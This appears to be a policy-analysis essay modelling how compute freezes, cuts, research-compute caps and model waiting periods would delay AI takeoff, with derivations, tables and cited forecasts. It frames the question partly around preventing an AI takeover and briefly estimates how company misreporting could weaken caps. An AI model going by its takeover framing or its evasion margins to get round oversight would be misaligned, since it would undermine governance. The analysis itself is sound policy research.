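A government could go further than a freeze and take chips away. Simulations in 2026 with a modified AI Futures Model estimated that a developer's progress would slow by a median factor of about six (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8) if it lost nine tenths of its research compute during takeoff. The simulations assumed equal proportional cuts to experiments, automated researchers and training.

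A short derivation explains why the slowdown is less than tenfold. The modified model counts training by the flow method, so each unit of compute is worth whatever the algorithms of the day make it worth. If T is the training compute used per year and E is the effective compute accumulated so far, then

growth rate of E = T × A / E

On the day of the cut, T falls to a tenth, and so does the growth rate. But algorithms keep improving while E hardly grows, so A/E rises and progress speeds up until E and A grow at the same rate. From then on, the slowdown in capability, N, equals the slowdown in algorithmic progress.

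Now compare the two paths at the same capability, E. The developer with a tenth of the compute grows N times more slowly, so its T × A must be N times smaller. Since its T is ten times smaller, its algorithms must be better:

A after the cut / A without the cut = 10 / N

Better algorithms are harder to improve. Let q be the factor by which the cut reduces research effort. By the research law,

N = q × (10/N)^β

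and solving for N gives

N = q^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

If β is close to zero, ideas get no harder to find and N is q. If β is very large, algorithms can hardly improve, so only compute matters and N is 10. The original derivation has the same two limits.

Estimates of q come mostly from asking researchers. The AI Futures Model uses about 2.5 for the effect of ten times more experiment compute. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites interviews in which researchers guessed that they would work 40 percent slower with a tenth of the compute, which makes q about 1.7. The table gives N for these two values of q and a higher one, calculated using assumed values of β.

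| Fall in research effort, q | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 7.4 |

The simulated median of six lies well inside this range and corresponds to a β of about 1.7 when q is 2.5. In the simulations, the slowdown hardly depends on when the cut comes during takeoff, and a cut two years before AI automates coding gives a median of about five. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving now.

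The result probably understates the effect of a real cut because it assumes developers never have to start over, which would take far longer with a tenth of the compute.

### Freezing compute instead of cutting it

The sixfold figure compares a tenfold cut with a freeze, not with ordinary growth, because compute stays constant on both paths. A freeze itself slows takeoff considerably. In the AI Futures Model, with one set of parameters, AI automates coding in 2030 and superintelligence follows 1.33 years later. If compute stops growing at the start of 2029, the time from automated coding to superintelligence triples to about four years.

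Multiplying the two factors gives a roughly 18-fold slowdown relative to ordinary growth, which would stretch a 16-month takeoff to about 24 years. A year under the cut would bring about three weeks of normal takeoff progress, so a tenfold cut is close to a complete halt while it lasts. The product is only an order-of-magnitude guide because the two estimates come from different runs with different assumptions about labor.

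The effect of a freeze also depends on when it starts. In the same model, stopping compute growth at the start of 2029 delays automated coding only to March 2031. Stopping it at the start of 2027 delays automated coding to 2039, so reaching it takes 12 years from that point instead of three. With the earlier freeze, developers have fewer chips and more progress left to make.

Under the research law, freezing compute removes about 70 percent of the growth in research effort, so algorithmic progress eventually falls to about 30 percent of its normal rate. Because the decline takes years, the average over the first 12 years is closer to half the normal rate. The freeze also ends the growth in training compute, which had supplied roughly half of all progress. Since the other half, from algorithms, continues at about half speed, overall progress over those 12 years averages about a quarter of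 its previous rate.

### If AI does the research

This changes if AI can do the research. Human researchers have to be recruited and trained, but a developer can run more AI researchers on the same chips whenever its software becomes more efficient. This creates a feedback loop that needs no new hardware, because the additional AI researchers find still better algorithms.

Davidson and Houlden put this into the research law. They let effort depend on AI labor, which grows in proportion to A, and on experiment compute, which stays fixed. If effort rises with A to the power p, then

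growth rate of A = constant × A^(p − β)

The key parameter is the return to software research, r = p/β. Progress speeds up when r is greater than 1, which means that each doubling of cumulative research labor more than doubles software quality. It slows down when r is less than 1.

They simulate what happens once AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. Each range below draws on some data, but none is a measurement.

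- The initial speed-up in software progress is between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.
- The return r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2.
- Software can improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits.

With compute frozen throughout, they estimate about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress happen in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years do.

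A hardware freeze would cause little delay if software progress had become much faster. Davidson and Houlden assume that compute and software have recently contributed equally to progress. If software progress becomes eight times as fast, and compute would have kept growing at its old rate without a freeze, compute accounts for a ninth of total growth. Under the constant-growth formula, a one-year freeze then delays a distant milestone by about six weeks, compared with six months without the speed-up. The delay is four months with a speed-up of 2 and 11 days with a speed-up of 32. These calculations leave out the contribution of new chips to experiments, so they underestimate the delay.

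The estimate of r is somewhat doubtful because a freeze itself lowers r. Davidson and Houlden start from 1.4, a figure for computer vision, and raise it to 4 because better training also makes models more capable and because fine-tuning and similar methods add further gains. They then reduce it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware, and finally to 1.2 because returns worsen over time. A slightly more pessimistic adjustment at any step would put r below 1. Even at 1.2, with their median value of 0.3 for p, each doubling of software takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. Over a single year, the initial speed-up matters much more than this acceleration.

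Having to retrain models slows the loop somewhat. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimates that software must double about six times, instead of five, before progress becomes twice as fast, if developers shorten their training runs along the way.

Tadepalli separates two things that r combines. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. Self-sustaining acceleration on fixed chips requires a return above 1 for both. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, and both returns exceed 1 in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading that percentage as a probability, since the inputs are noisy and historical. The model also leaves out experiment and training compute, which a freeze would make scarce.

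The distinction is useful for comparing types of pause. A ban on training stronger models would hold capability roughly constant, even if researchers kept making existing models cheaper to run. Humans would still have to do the research tasks that AI could not, and those tasks would limit total research output. With Tadepalli's central value for how well one task can substitute for another, an AI that can do half of all research tasks could raise output at most about sixfold, however many copies a company ran. Under a hardware freeze that allowed training, this limit could rise as models became able to do more of the tasks.

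*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives more reason to doubt that acceleration is already under way. It measures AI by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and calculates that acceleration sustains itself if one more point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Since coding agents appeared, the gain has averaged at most about 9 percent a point. That figure is based on a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported, which the paper treats as an overestimate. But this average covers a period in which AI's usefulness rose steeply. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

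### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

Much of the disagreement is about whether labor can replace experiments. A larger or smarter staff might design better tests, learn more from small models and waste fewer runs. Or it might just produce more ideas that can't be tested until chips are available.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to determine whether labor can replace compute in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies shift between labor and compute when the relative prices change. If it is above 1, labor can largely replace compute, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute eventually holds back research, however much labor there is.

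They estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted research compute in raw operations, but about zero when they counted the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models. Computation has become much cheaper relative to wages, but frontier experiments have become more expensive because frontier models have grown so fast.

Neither estimate is very reliable. There are only 27 observations, and the researchers had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments in advance, as they acknowledge, and may largely explain the second result.

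If algorithmic progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, as the second version assumes, growth in compute hasn't given researchers more of them, because each experiment grew along with the models. A freeze that stopped frontier models from growing would leave that number unchanged. AI labor could not speed up research by much, but algorithmic progress need not slow down either, so the delay would be closer to the half-year in the first table's constant-growth column than to the full year. An experiment bottleneck is therefore a better argument against runaway progress on fixed chips than for expecting a freeze to stop algorithmic progress.

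METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides newer evidence, from inside a company, on how much AI already speeds up research. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI probably drove much of the acceleration but has no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times for the overall speed-up and says that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent more. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

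Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concludes that a twofold speed-up from extra labor rules out the strongest bottleneck views, under which more labor would hardly help. He changes his overall view of bottlenecks only slightly, because experiments could still limit progress later and some algorithms may work only at scales developers have not yet reached.

Even this may be too favorable to the case for software-only progress. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time, so its researchers were getting more chips along with more AI help. Their experience is weak evidence about a company whose supply of chips has stopped growing. A twofold gain is also well below the limit in the AI Futures Model, where additional coding labor can raise research effort at most 15-fold unless experiment compute grows too.

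## Waiting periods and compute limits that slow progress without stopping it

A mild rule that stays in force can delay AI progress more than a longer one-time interruption, because it slows every later step of research, while the delay from a single interruption shrinks over time. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports simulations of both. Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland considers slightly too low. Requiring every new model to wait 14 days before it can help with research delays AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

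Most current proposals for slowing AI research without stopping it are compute caps or deployment lags. A compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that it may use to make AI more capable. A deployment lag, or waiting period, requires the company to do its research with models of at least a certain age. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares the two.

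### Capping research compute

The AI Futures Project proposes that companies reserve 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish, leaving 5 percent for capability research. Gan models a somewhat looser rule, under which the share for capability research falls from 50 percent to 7.7 percent at the start of the takeoff period and stays there.

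The delay follows from the same research equation as the delay from a halt. If the cap cuts the research share from x₀ to x₁, it slows research by a factor of

m = (x₀ / x₁)^ε

With a research elasticity of 0.5, m is the square root of 0.5 / 0.077, or 2.55. Research capacity still grows at its usual rate γ, so by time t the developer has done

(e^(γt) − 1) / (m × γ)

of research. A milestone due at time u requires (e^(γu) − 1) / γ, so it arrives when

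e^(γt) = 1 + m × (e^(γu) − 1)

The net delay is

D = (1/γ) × ln[m − (m − 1) × e^(−γu)]

In Gan's scenario, research capacity doubles every 12 months and takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, so e^(γu) is 2.83. Under the cap, capacity has to grow to 1 + 2.55 × 1.83 = 5.66 times its starting level. That takes 30 months, so takeoff ends 12 months late.

A single halt at the start would have to last about 23 months to delay the end of takeoff by the same amount. The halt formula requires e^(γδ) to equal 5.66 − 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, and capacity takes 23.2 months to grow by that factor. The developer would finish the whole takeoff period in the 6.8 months after the halt.

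The next table gives the calculated results for several caps in Gan's scenario. In every row, the research share was 50 percent before the cap.

| Share left for capability research | Slowdown factor, m | Delay to the end of takeoff (months) | Longest delay to any later milestone (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 15% | 1.8 | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 10.2 | 13.9 |
| 7.7% | 2.5 | 12.0 | 16.2 |
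| 5% | 3.2 | 15.1 | 19.9 |

The last column shows that the delay from a constant cap eventually stops growing. If a company's compute doubles every six months, then in 16.2 months 7.7 percent of its chips will provide as much compute as the 50 percent it uses for research today. The cap therefore puts research compute 16.2 months behind its old schedule, and it can't delay milestones by more than that. To keep adding delay, a regulator would have to tighten the cap as companies acquire more chips. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* favors limits on research compute that change over time, and the AI Futures Project would adjust the required shares in response to measured capabilities.

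Slower chip growth makes a given cap more effective. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, the 7.7 percent cap would delay the end of an 18-month takeoff by 14.9 months.

A longer takeoff increases the delay from a cap but reduces the delay from a halt. The 7.7 percent cap causes a delay of 8.4 months if takeoff would have lasted nine months and 14.8 months if it would have lasted 36, because the cap has longer to act. A 23-month halt at the start causes a delay of 17.1 months in the nine-month case and 5.2 months in the 36-month case. A regulator who fears a very fast takeoff would therefore get more delay from the halt.

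A cap loses much of its effect if it is lifted. If the government lifts the 7.7 percent cap after a year, the developer can immediately use half of its enlarged stock of chips for research, and takeoff ends only 3.4 months late. A complete halt of the same length delays it by 5.2 months.

A cap can also start before AI automates software engineering. The AI Futures Project expects an earlier start to delay that milestone but extend takeoff by less. Gan's equation gives the same result if it also holds before takeoff. If the 7.7 percent cap begins a year before the milestone is due, the milestone arrives 9.9 months late and takeoff lasts 22.3 months, compared with 30 months if the cap begins with takeoff. An early halt shortens takeoff instead of extending it.

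### The 15 percent proposal

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping capability research at 15 percent of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They expect that a year would not be enough to prevent an AI takeover unless governments used it to agree on something more durable.

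Their broad definition of capability research covers training stronger models, running experiments, generating or filtering data, and running AI systems that help with any of these. It also covers work that improves both safety and capabilities. In their example of a company without a cap, 64 percent of compute goes directly to capability research. Another 2 percent serves customers but also counts because the company later trains on the data it produces, which brings the total to 66 percent.

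Gan's formula offers a rough check on the one-year figure. Going from 66 to 15 percent is a 4.4-fold cut in research compute. In Gan's 18-month scenario, a cut of that size at the start delays the end of takeoff by 9.3 months. That assumes an elasticity of 0.5, which may be too low, because a company with less research compute also trains smaller models and runs fewer AI researchers. The simulations in which a tenfold cut slows progress sixfold imply an elasticity of about 0.78, which raises the delay to 11.2 months.

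Both results are close to a year, but they assume an 18-month takeoff that begins when the cap does. The AI Futures Project now expects faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that AI will probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A cap that began in January would then be in place for only months before that milestone, and Gan's formula gives a shorter delay when less time remains.

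Safety research can also advance capabilities, which weakens a cap. In modeling its own proposal, the AI Futures Project assumes this effect equals that of another 5 percent of compute. In Gan's scenario, raising the effective research share from 5 to 10 percent cuts the delay from 15.1 to 10.2 months.

Misreporting would have a similar effect. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that additional auditing measures could limit errors in companies' disclosures to about 6 percent, even if the companies tried hard to evade the rules. If a company used that margin to hide research on 6 percent of its chips, its true research share would be 21 percent instead of the permitted 15 percent, and the 9.3-month delay would fall to 7.0 months.

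### Waiting before a new model may do research

A waiting period delays the use of new models in AI research without reducing the compute available for that research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes waiting 60 to 90 days before using a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day waiting period.

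In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) add a waiting period for new AI models to the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In this simulation, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. They attribute the modest effect to research continuing with the best AI model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly weaker than the newest one.

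Lifland estimates the effect on two earlier milestones, assuming a 60- to 90-day wait begins in January 2027 and a 14-day wait applies throughout takeoff. All his figures are medians of wide distributions.

| Length of wait | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
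| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delay starts at roughly the length of the waiting period and grows with each milestone, because researchers using an older model take longer to produce the next one. That model then goes through its own waiting period before they can use it.

The size of the slowdown depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose better AI would double the speed of research every 120 days. With a 60-day-old model, researchers work at 2^(−60/120), or 71 percent, of the speed they could reach with the newest one. If the doubling time were 30 days, they would work at 25 percent. But once research slows, developers make less progress in 60 days, so a 60-day-old model is not as far behind, which limits the slowdown.

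That explains why longer waits cause less delay per day. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.6 days for a 14-day wait but 2.1 days for a 60-day wait. Gan's scenario, in which research productivity depends on the model the developer had several months earlier, has the same pattern with weaker effects. In numerical solutions of his equation, a two-month lag delays the end of takeoff by 2.6 months and a nine-month lag delays it by 7.6 months. Gan sets the lag at 21 months, the length needed to delay the end of takeoff by a year.

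Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting periods in his proposal would not provide that much time. A crude extrapolation from their two results suggests that delaying superintelligence by one year would require a wait of about seven months. That is much longer than 90 days and not far from the nine months that the AI Futures Project suggested in August.

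These forecasts depend on AI improving very quickly. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) gives July 2027 as the AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts in nearly every field, with compute growing about 2.8-fold a year. In one variant, AI improves more slowly at judging whether a gain on an experimental measure has real value, a skill that is hard to train. That change alone moves the date from June 2027 to February 2029. If AI improved that slowly, the wait would probably slow research less, because a 60-day-old model would be closer to the newest one.

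### What the wait covers

The estimates also depend on which improvements the rule covers. Lifland assumes that the wait applies to every incremental improvement, which he acknowledges is generous. Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities," so a company might avoid the wait by making many improvements that are each too small to count.

annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes a rule that would close this gap. It compares each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements add up until they trigger a new one. The company registers a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, which starts the clock, and for a fixed number of days it may use that version only for safety testing.

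Under annawang's preferred rule, a company can keep training the same model, so it can have a much stronger model in training than the one its researchers are using. annawang rejects a stricter version that would prevent this further training, partly because it would create an overhang of unused algorithmic improvements. It would also give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

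### Which milestones arrive later

The next table compares four restrictions in Gan's scenario, all beginning at the start of takeoff. The halt, the cap and the 21-month lag each delay the end of takeoff by about a year. All figures are in months, calculated from Gan's equations.

| Milestone on the capability index | Date at full speed | Delay from a 23-month halt | Delay from a 7.7% cap | Delay from a nine-month lag | Delay from a 21-month lag |
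|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the start | 0 | 23.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One quarter | 11.0 | 15.8 | 9.5 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| One half | 15.1 | 13.5 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| Three quarters | 17.0 | 12.5 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 9.9 |
| End of takeoff | 18.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 12.1 |

The halt delays the earliest milestones most. The cap adds most of its delay in the first quarter of the index, where research takes longest. The lags have little effect at first but slow research more as AI becomes more useful to it.

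The AI Futures Project considers extra time more valuable near the end of takeoff, when going too fast is riskier and AI is good enough to help with safety research. At full speed, the developer crosses the upper half of the capability index in 2.9 months. This takes 1.4 months after the 23-month halt, 3.8 months under the cap, 6.0 months under the nine-month lag, and 7.6 months under the 21-month lag. The nine-month lag therefore gives safety researchers more time with highly capable AI than the cap does, although takeoff ends over four months sooner under the lag.

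A freeze would shift even more of the delay to the end. Under this rule, companies could never use models above a fixed capability level for research, however old they are. If the limit were set at the level AI had reached at the start of takeoff, the period would last about 30 months, with 9.2 of those months spent in the upper half of the index. The AI Futures Project thinks a single country could adopt a freeze only if the limit were fairly high, which would reduce the delay.

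The timing also matters to a country trying to stay ahead of a rival. If it must reach every level of capability no more than a year late, it can't halt for more than 12 months, and a 12-month halt would delay the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months. A cap or a lag could delay the end of takeoff by the full year without exceeding that limit.

### Whether AI or compute drives research

The case for a lag over a cap depends partly on how much AI speeds up AI research. In Gan's scenario, research productivity rises tenfold over an 18-month takeoff, and a nine-month lag delays the end of takeoff by 7.6 months. If productivity rose a hundredfold over the same 18 months, the lag would cause a delay of 11.6 months. If AI did not speed up research at all, the lag would cause no delay. The delay from the 7.7 percent cap is the same in all three cases, and so is the delay from a halt.

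The lag has its largest effect if takeoff is fast and therefore dangerous, which the AI Futures Project considers an advantage. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might also accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. But the evidence from companies on how much AI speeds up its own development is disputed. Lifland and colleagues report that METR guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute, and that METR's estimate of AI's contribution includes some of the progress due to that extra compute.

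Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labor (human and AI combined) to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. The 4.4-fold cut in research compute under the 15 percent proposal would therefore slow software progress by a factor of 1.9, even if labor stayed the same. A waiting period would have to make research labor 3.4 times less productive to have the same effect. A 60-day wait would do that only if a two-month-old model were several times less useful for research than the newest one.

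Tadepalli concludes that his estimate favors rules that restrict research compute. elifland and romeo also think caps are about as good as lags, or slightly better. They would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more effect later. They think the choice is close enough that if one is much more feasible, advocates should push for that one.

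## Whether spending keeps growing and how fast developers catch up

In the constant-growth example, effective compute normally grows tenfold a year, and a two-year pause with flat spending delays a distant milestone by 0.8 years. That figure depends on guesses about how investors would react, how quickly developers could use what had accumulated during the pause, and how fast AI would have progressed without it. Under other plausible guesses, a two-year pause delays the milestone by anywhere from nothing to more than three years.

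### Spending during the pause

Let spending grow during the pause at a fraction f of its normal rate, so that f = 1 means business as usual and f = 0 means no growth. The pause then removes (1 − f) × g_S of growth a year, and the constant-growth formula gives a distant milestone a delay of

D = δ × (1 − f) × g_S / g

In the example, spending accounts for 0.40 of the 1.00 orders of magnitude of yearly growth, so each 0.1 change in f shifts the delay by about a month. The delays in the table are calculated.

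| Spending on the hardware behind the largest run, over two years | f | Net delay, distant milestone (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 6.3-fold, as normal | 1 | 0 |
| Grows 2.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Does not grow | 0 | 0.8 |
| Falls by half | −0.4 | 1.1 |

Spending in this sense differs from yearly chip purchases, because chips bought before the pause keep working. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that companies that stop raising their capital expenditure can still enlarge their stock of compute for years. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, so that year's purchases made up two thirds of it. If companies kept spending the same amount on chips each year, and a dollar bought 30 percent more computation each year, a rough calculation shows the stock tripling over two years instead of growing ninefold, which is half the normal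 growth in orders of magnitude. In the formula, flat purchases correspond to an f of about 0.3 and a delay of 0.55 years instead of 0.8.

Companies might keep buying that much during a pause because research at the leading developers probably uses only a minority of the world's AI chips. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. If the other four divided theirs as OpenAI did, halting all research at the five would free at most about a quarter of the world's AI chips. Pausing only final training runs would free far less, because Epoch AI estimates that those runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

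Customers could soon absorb the freed chips. Sevilla estimates that demand for tokens grows roughly tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them grows 3.4-fold. At that pace, growing use of existing models would take up a quarter of the world's chips in about six weeks. If demand only doubled each year, this would take five months, and after two years the world would need about three times its present stock of chips. Flat chip budgets would provide roughly that many. Existing models also have room to spread, since only 47 percent of software developers used AI every day in a mid-2025 survey that Sevilla cites.

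The opposing case is that companies are doing much of today's buying because they expect better models. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a June finding that capital spending by those four and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the same quarter. Companies that spend more than their cash flow need lenders and shareholders who believe in future growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute, but it considers a world without a pause. Demand for existing models might also weaken. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter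 of 2026, largely because customers rushed to use its models for coding and agentic work, and that growth is hard to imagine with the models of two years earlier.

*Financial Costs of an AI Pause* (2026), a post on the Bayesian Investor blog, quantifies this pessimistic case. It models a two-year international pause from the start of 2028, in which spending on training initially falls by 90 percent and cheaper chips then encourage more use of existing models. Growth in AI revenue drops from 63 percent a year to −2 percent in the first year and recovers to 33 percent in the second. If hardware spending followed revenue, f would be about 0.28 and the delay in the example would be 0.6 years, close to the result for flat purchases. The post describes its assumptions as "fairly arbitrary", and the closeness of the two results is partly luck. Still, an f near 0.3 is a reasonable guess for a halt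 on all frontier research, and f should be nearer to 1 if the law stops only the largest runs.

A short pause might reduce investment nearly as much as a long one. In the post's model, the S&P 500 immediately falls by 27.5 percent if the pause lasts one year and by 29.6 percent if it lasts four. Chip orders may not react as share prices do, but if they did, a one-year pause would cause more delay per month of pause than a four-year one.

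### A limit on the speed of catch-up

The constant-growth formula lets developers jump in a day to everything the accumulated inputs allow. Now suppose that capability can rise no faster than r orders of magnitude a year after the pause. The best model stays at zero for δ years, so at a later time t it stands at

r × (t − δ)

A milestone due after u years requires capability g × u. Setting the two equal gives the arrival date:

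t = δ + u × g / r

Subtracting u gives the net delay:

D = δ − u × (1 − g/r)

This holds until developers have caught up. If nothing was frozen, they catch up when D reaches zero, and later milestones arrive on time. If some inputs were frozen, D stops falling at δ × g_f / g, the permanent delay from the constant-growth formula. The two simplified models from AI Impacts are the limiting cases. If r is infinite, developers return to the underlying curve immediately and D is δ − u, while if r equals g, they never gain on the curve and D is δ.

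The table shows the calculated delay, in years, from a two-year pause that freezes only training. It compares two catch-up speeds with an immediate jump. Normal growth is one order of magnitude a year.

| Milestone due after | Immediate jump | r = 4 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.75 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 2 years | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
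| 5 years | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At four times the normal speed, developers need eight months after the pause to catch up. At twice the normal speed they need two years, and a milestone due on the day the pause ends arrives a year late. If spending was also frozen, every delay is at least 0.8 years, and the limit on catch-up speed affects only milestones due within 1.6 years of the start of the pause at four times the normal speed, or 2.4 years at twice the normal speed. A slow catch-up therefore mostly affects near milestones, and it spreads out capabilities that would otherwise all arrive on one day.

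Nobody has measured r, which depends heavily on whether developers already have the chips. A lab that uses a tenth of its research compute for final runs could make its next run up to ten times larger by giving up every experiment. If that run took five months, capability would rise by one order of magnitude, at a rate of about 2.4 orders of magnitude a year. However, few labs could combine all their chips in a single run, and one that did would have no more compute to divert from experiments.

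Catch-up would be much slower if chip purchases had stopped and developers had to build capacity again. Epoch AI estimates lead times of half a year for up to $1 billion of chips, one to two years for a data center costing around $3 billion, and four to five years for a new cutting-edge chip factory. Construction can be faster, as when xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data center, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. But a developer that had to wait two years for a tenfold expansion would gain only half an order of magnitude a year from hardware, which leaves little room for r to exceed g.

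The formula also works when r is below g. If growth after the two-year pause ran at 80 percent of its old rate, D would be 2 + 0.25 × u, so a milestone due after five years would arrive 3.25 years late and the delay would keep growing. *Financial Costs of an AI Pause* assumes a slowdown of this kind, in which regulation after the pause allows AI's cognitive abilities to improve at only half their unrestricted rate. By a calculation from its revenue forecasts, the industry is about a year and a half behind its old path in 2029 and about five and a half years behind in 2040. Most of that delay comes from the regulation after the pause.

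### Whether other technologies caught up

History might show which values of r are realistic. Jeffrey Heninger's *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* looked for technologies that had a clear trend of improvement, were paused by something external, and then grew rapidly back to the old trend because an input had kept improving during the pause. Chips are such an input for AI, as engines are for cars.

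Heninger went through several hundred graphs. Most came from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries usually show a technology's cost and output over time. The rest came from 21 case studies of sudden technological progress. He also looked for technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalized.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not resume in earnest until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Once a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose very fast for two years but stalled again before quite reaching the old trend. In the formula's terms, r was well above g, but only briefly. Heninger adds that few people had much money or interest invested in the record, and that someone might have fitted a jet engine to a car earlier if more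 had been at stake.

Two other graphs showed progress slowing and then speeding up, but nothing outside the technology caused the slowdown. Optical cables stopped improving for a time because one new generation required three design changes at once, and then they returned to trend. Particle accelerators alternated between slow and fast progress as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them. Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, was a ban that was later fully lifted, and brewing and distilling presumably kept improving abroad. Heninger could not find usable data on production costs, but people drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in price.

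He concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, so r would be no higher than g. Some of his reasons concern r. Temporary bans often leave permanent restrictions behind, as when scientists ended a moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments in 1975 but replaced it with strict guidelines. His other reasons concern f. A ban gives investors and students reason to think that a technology may not become as important as they expected. Venture capital could return soon after the ban ended, but researchers who had changed careers would take longer to replace.

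The study is weaker evidence than its one-word answer, "No", implies. It covers hundreds of graphs, but only those with an external pause can show what happens after one. Heninger discusses in detail only two interruptions that clearly had external causes and later ended. One was followed by partial catch-up, and the other has no cost data. Many more graphs had pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but he does not report how many of those pauses had external causes.

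His first search also looked for a return to the old trendline. The constant-growth formula predicts an incomplete return whenever an input stops growing, so the search could have missed a technology that regained 60 percent of its lost progress. The databases also leave out some candidates, such as battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleship building from 1922 until the end of 1936, and American warship production surged a few years later, though the approach of war explains the surge at least as well as a backlog of better designs does.

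A reader's comment on AI Impacts questions the comparison between AI and other technologies. Progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, so nothing accumulates when that research stops, but progress in AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper through a pause. That is a good reason to expect more catch-up from AI than from most of the graphs. However, a pause could also slow improvements in compute, because AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only market for Google's TPUs, whereas fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines. The study gives good reason to doubt a full return to trend, but much less reason to rule out a partial one.

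### When AI progress would have slowed anyway

A pause leaves developers with less effective compute than they would otherwise have had, and the delay is the time they need to make up the shortfall. A shortfall of one order of magnitude causes a one-year delay if effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, and a two-year delay if growth has slowed to half that rate. The delay depends on the growth rate around the time the milestone arrives, which may be years after the pause.

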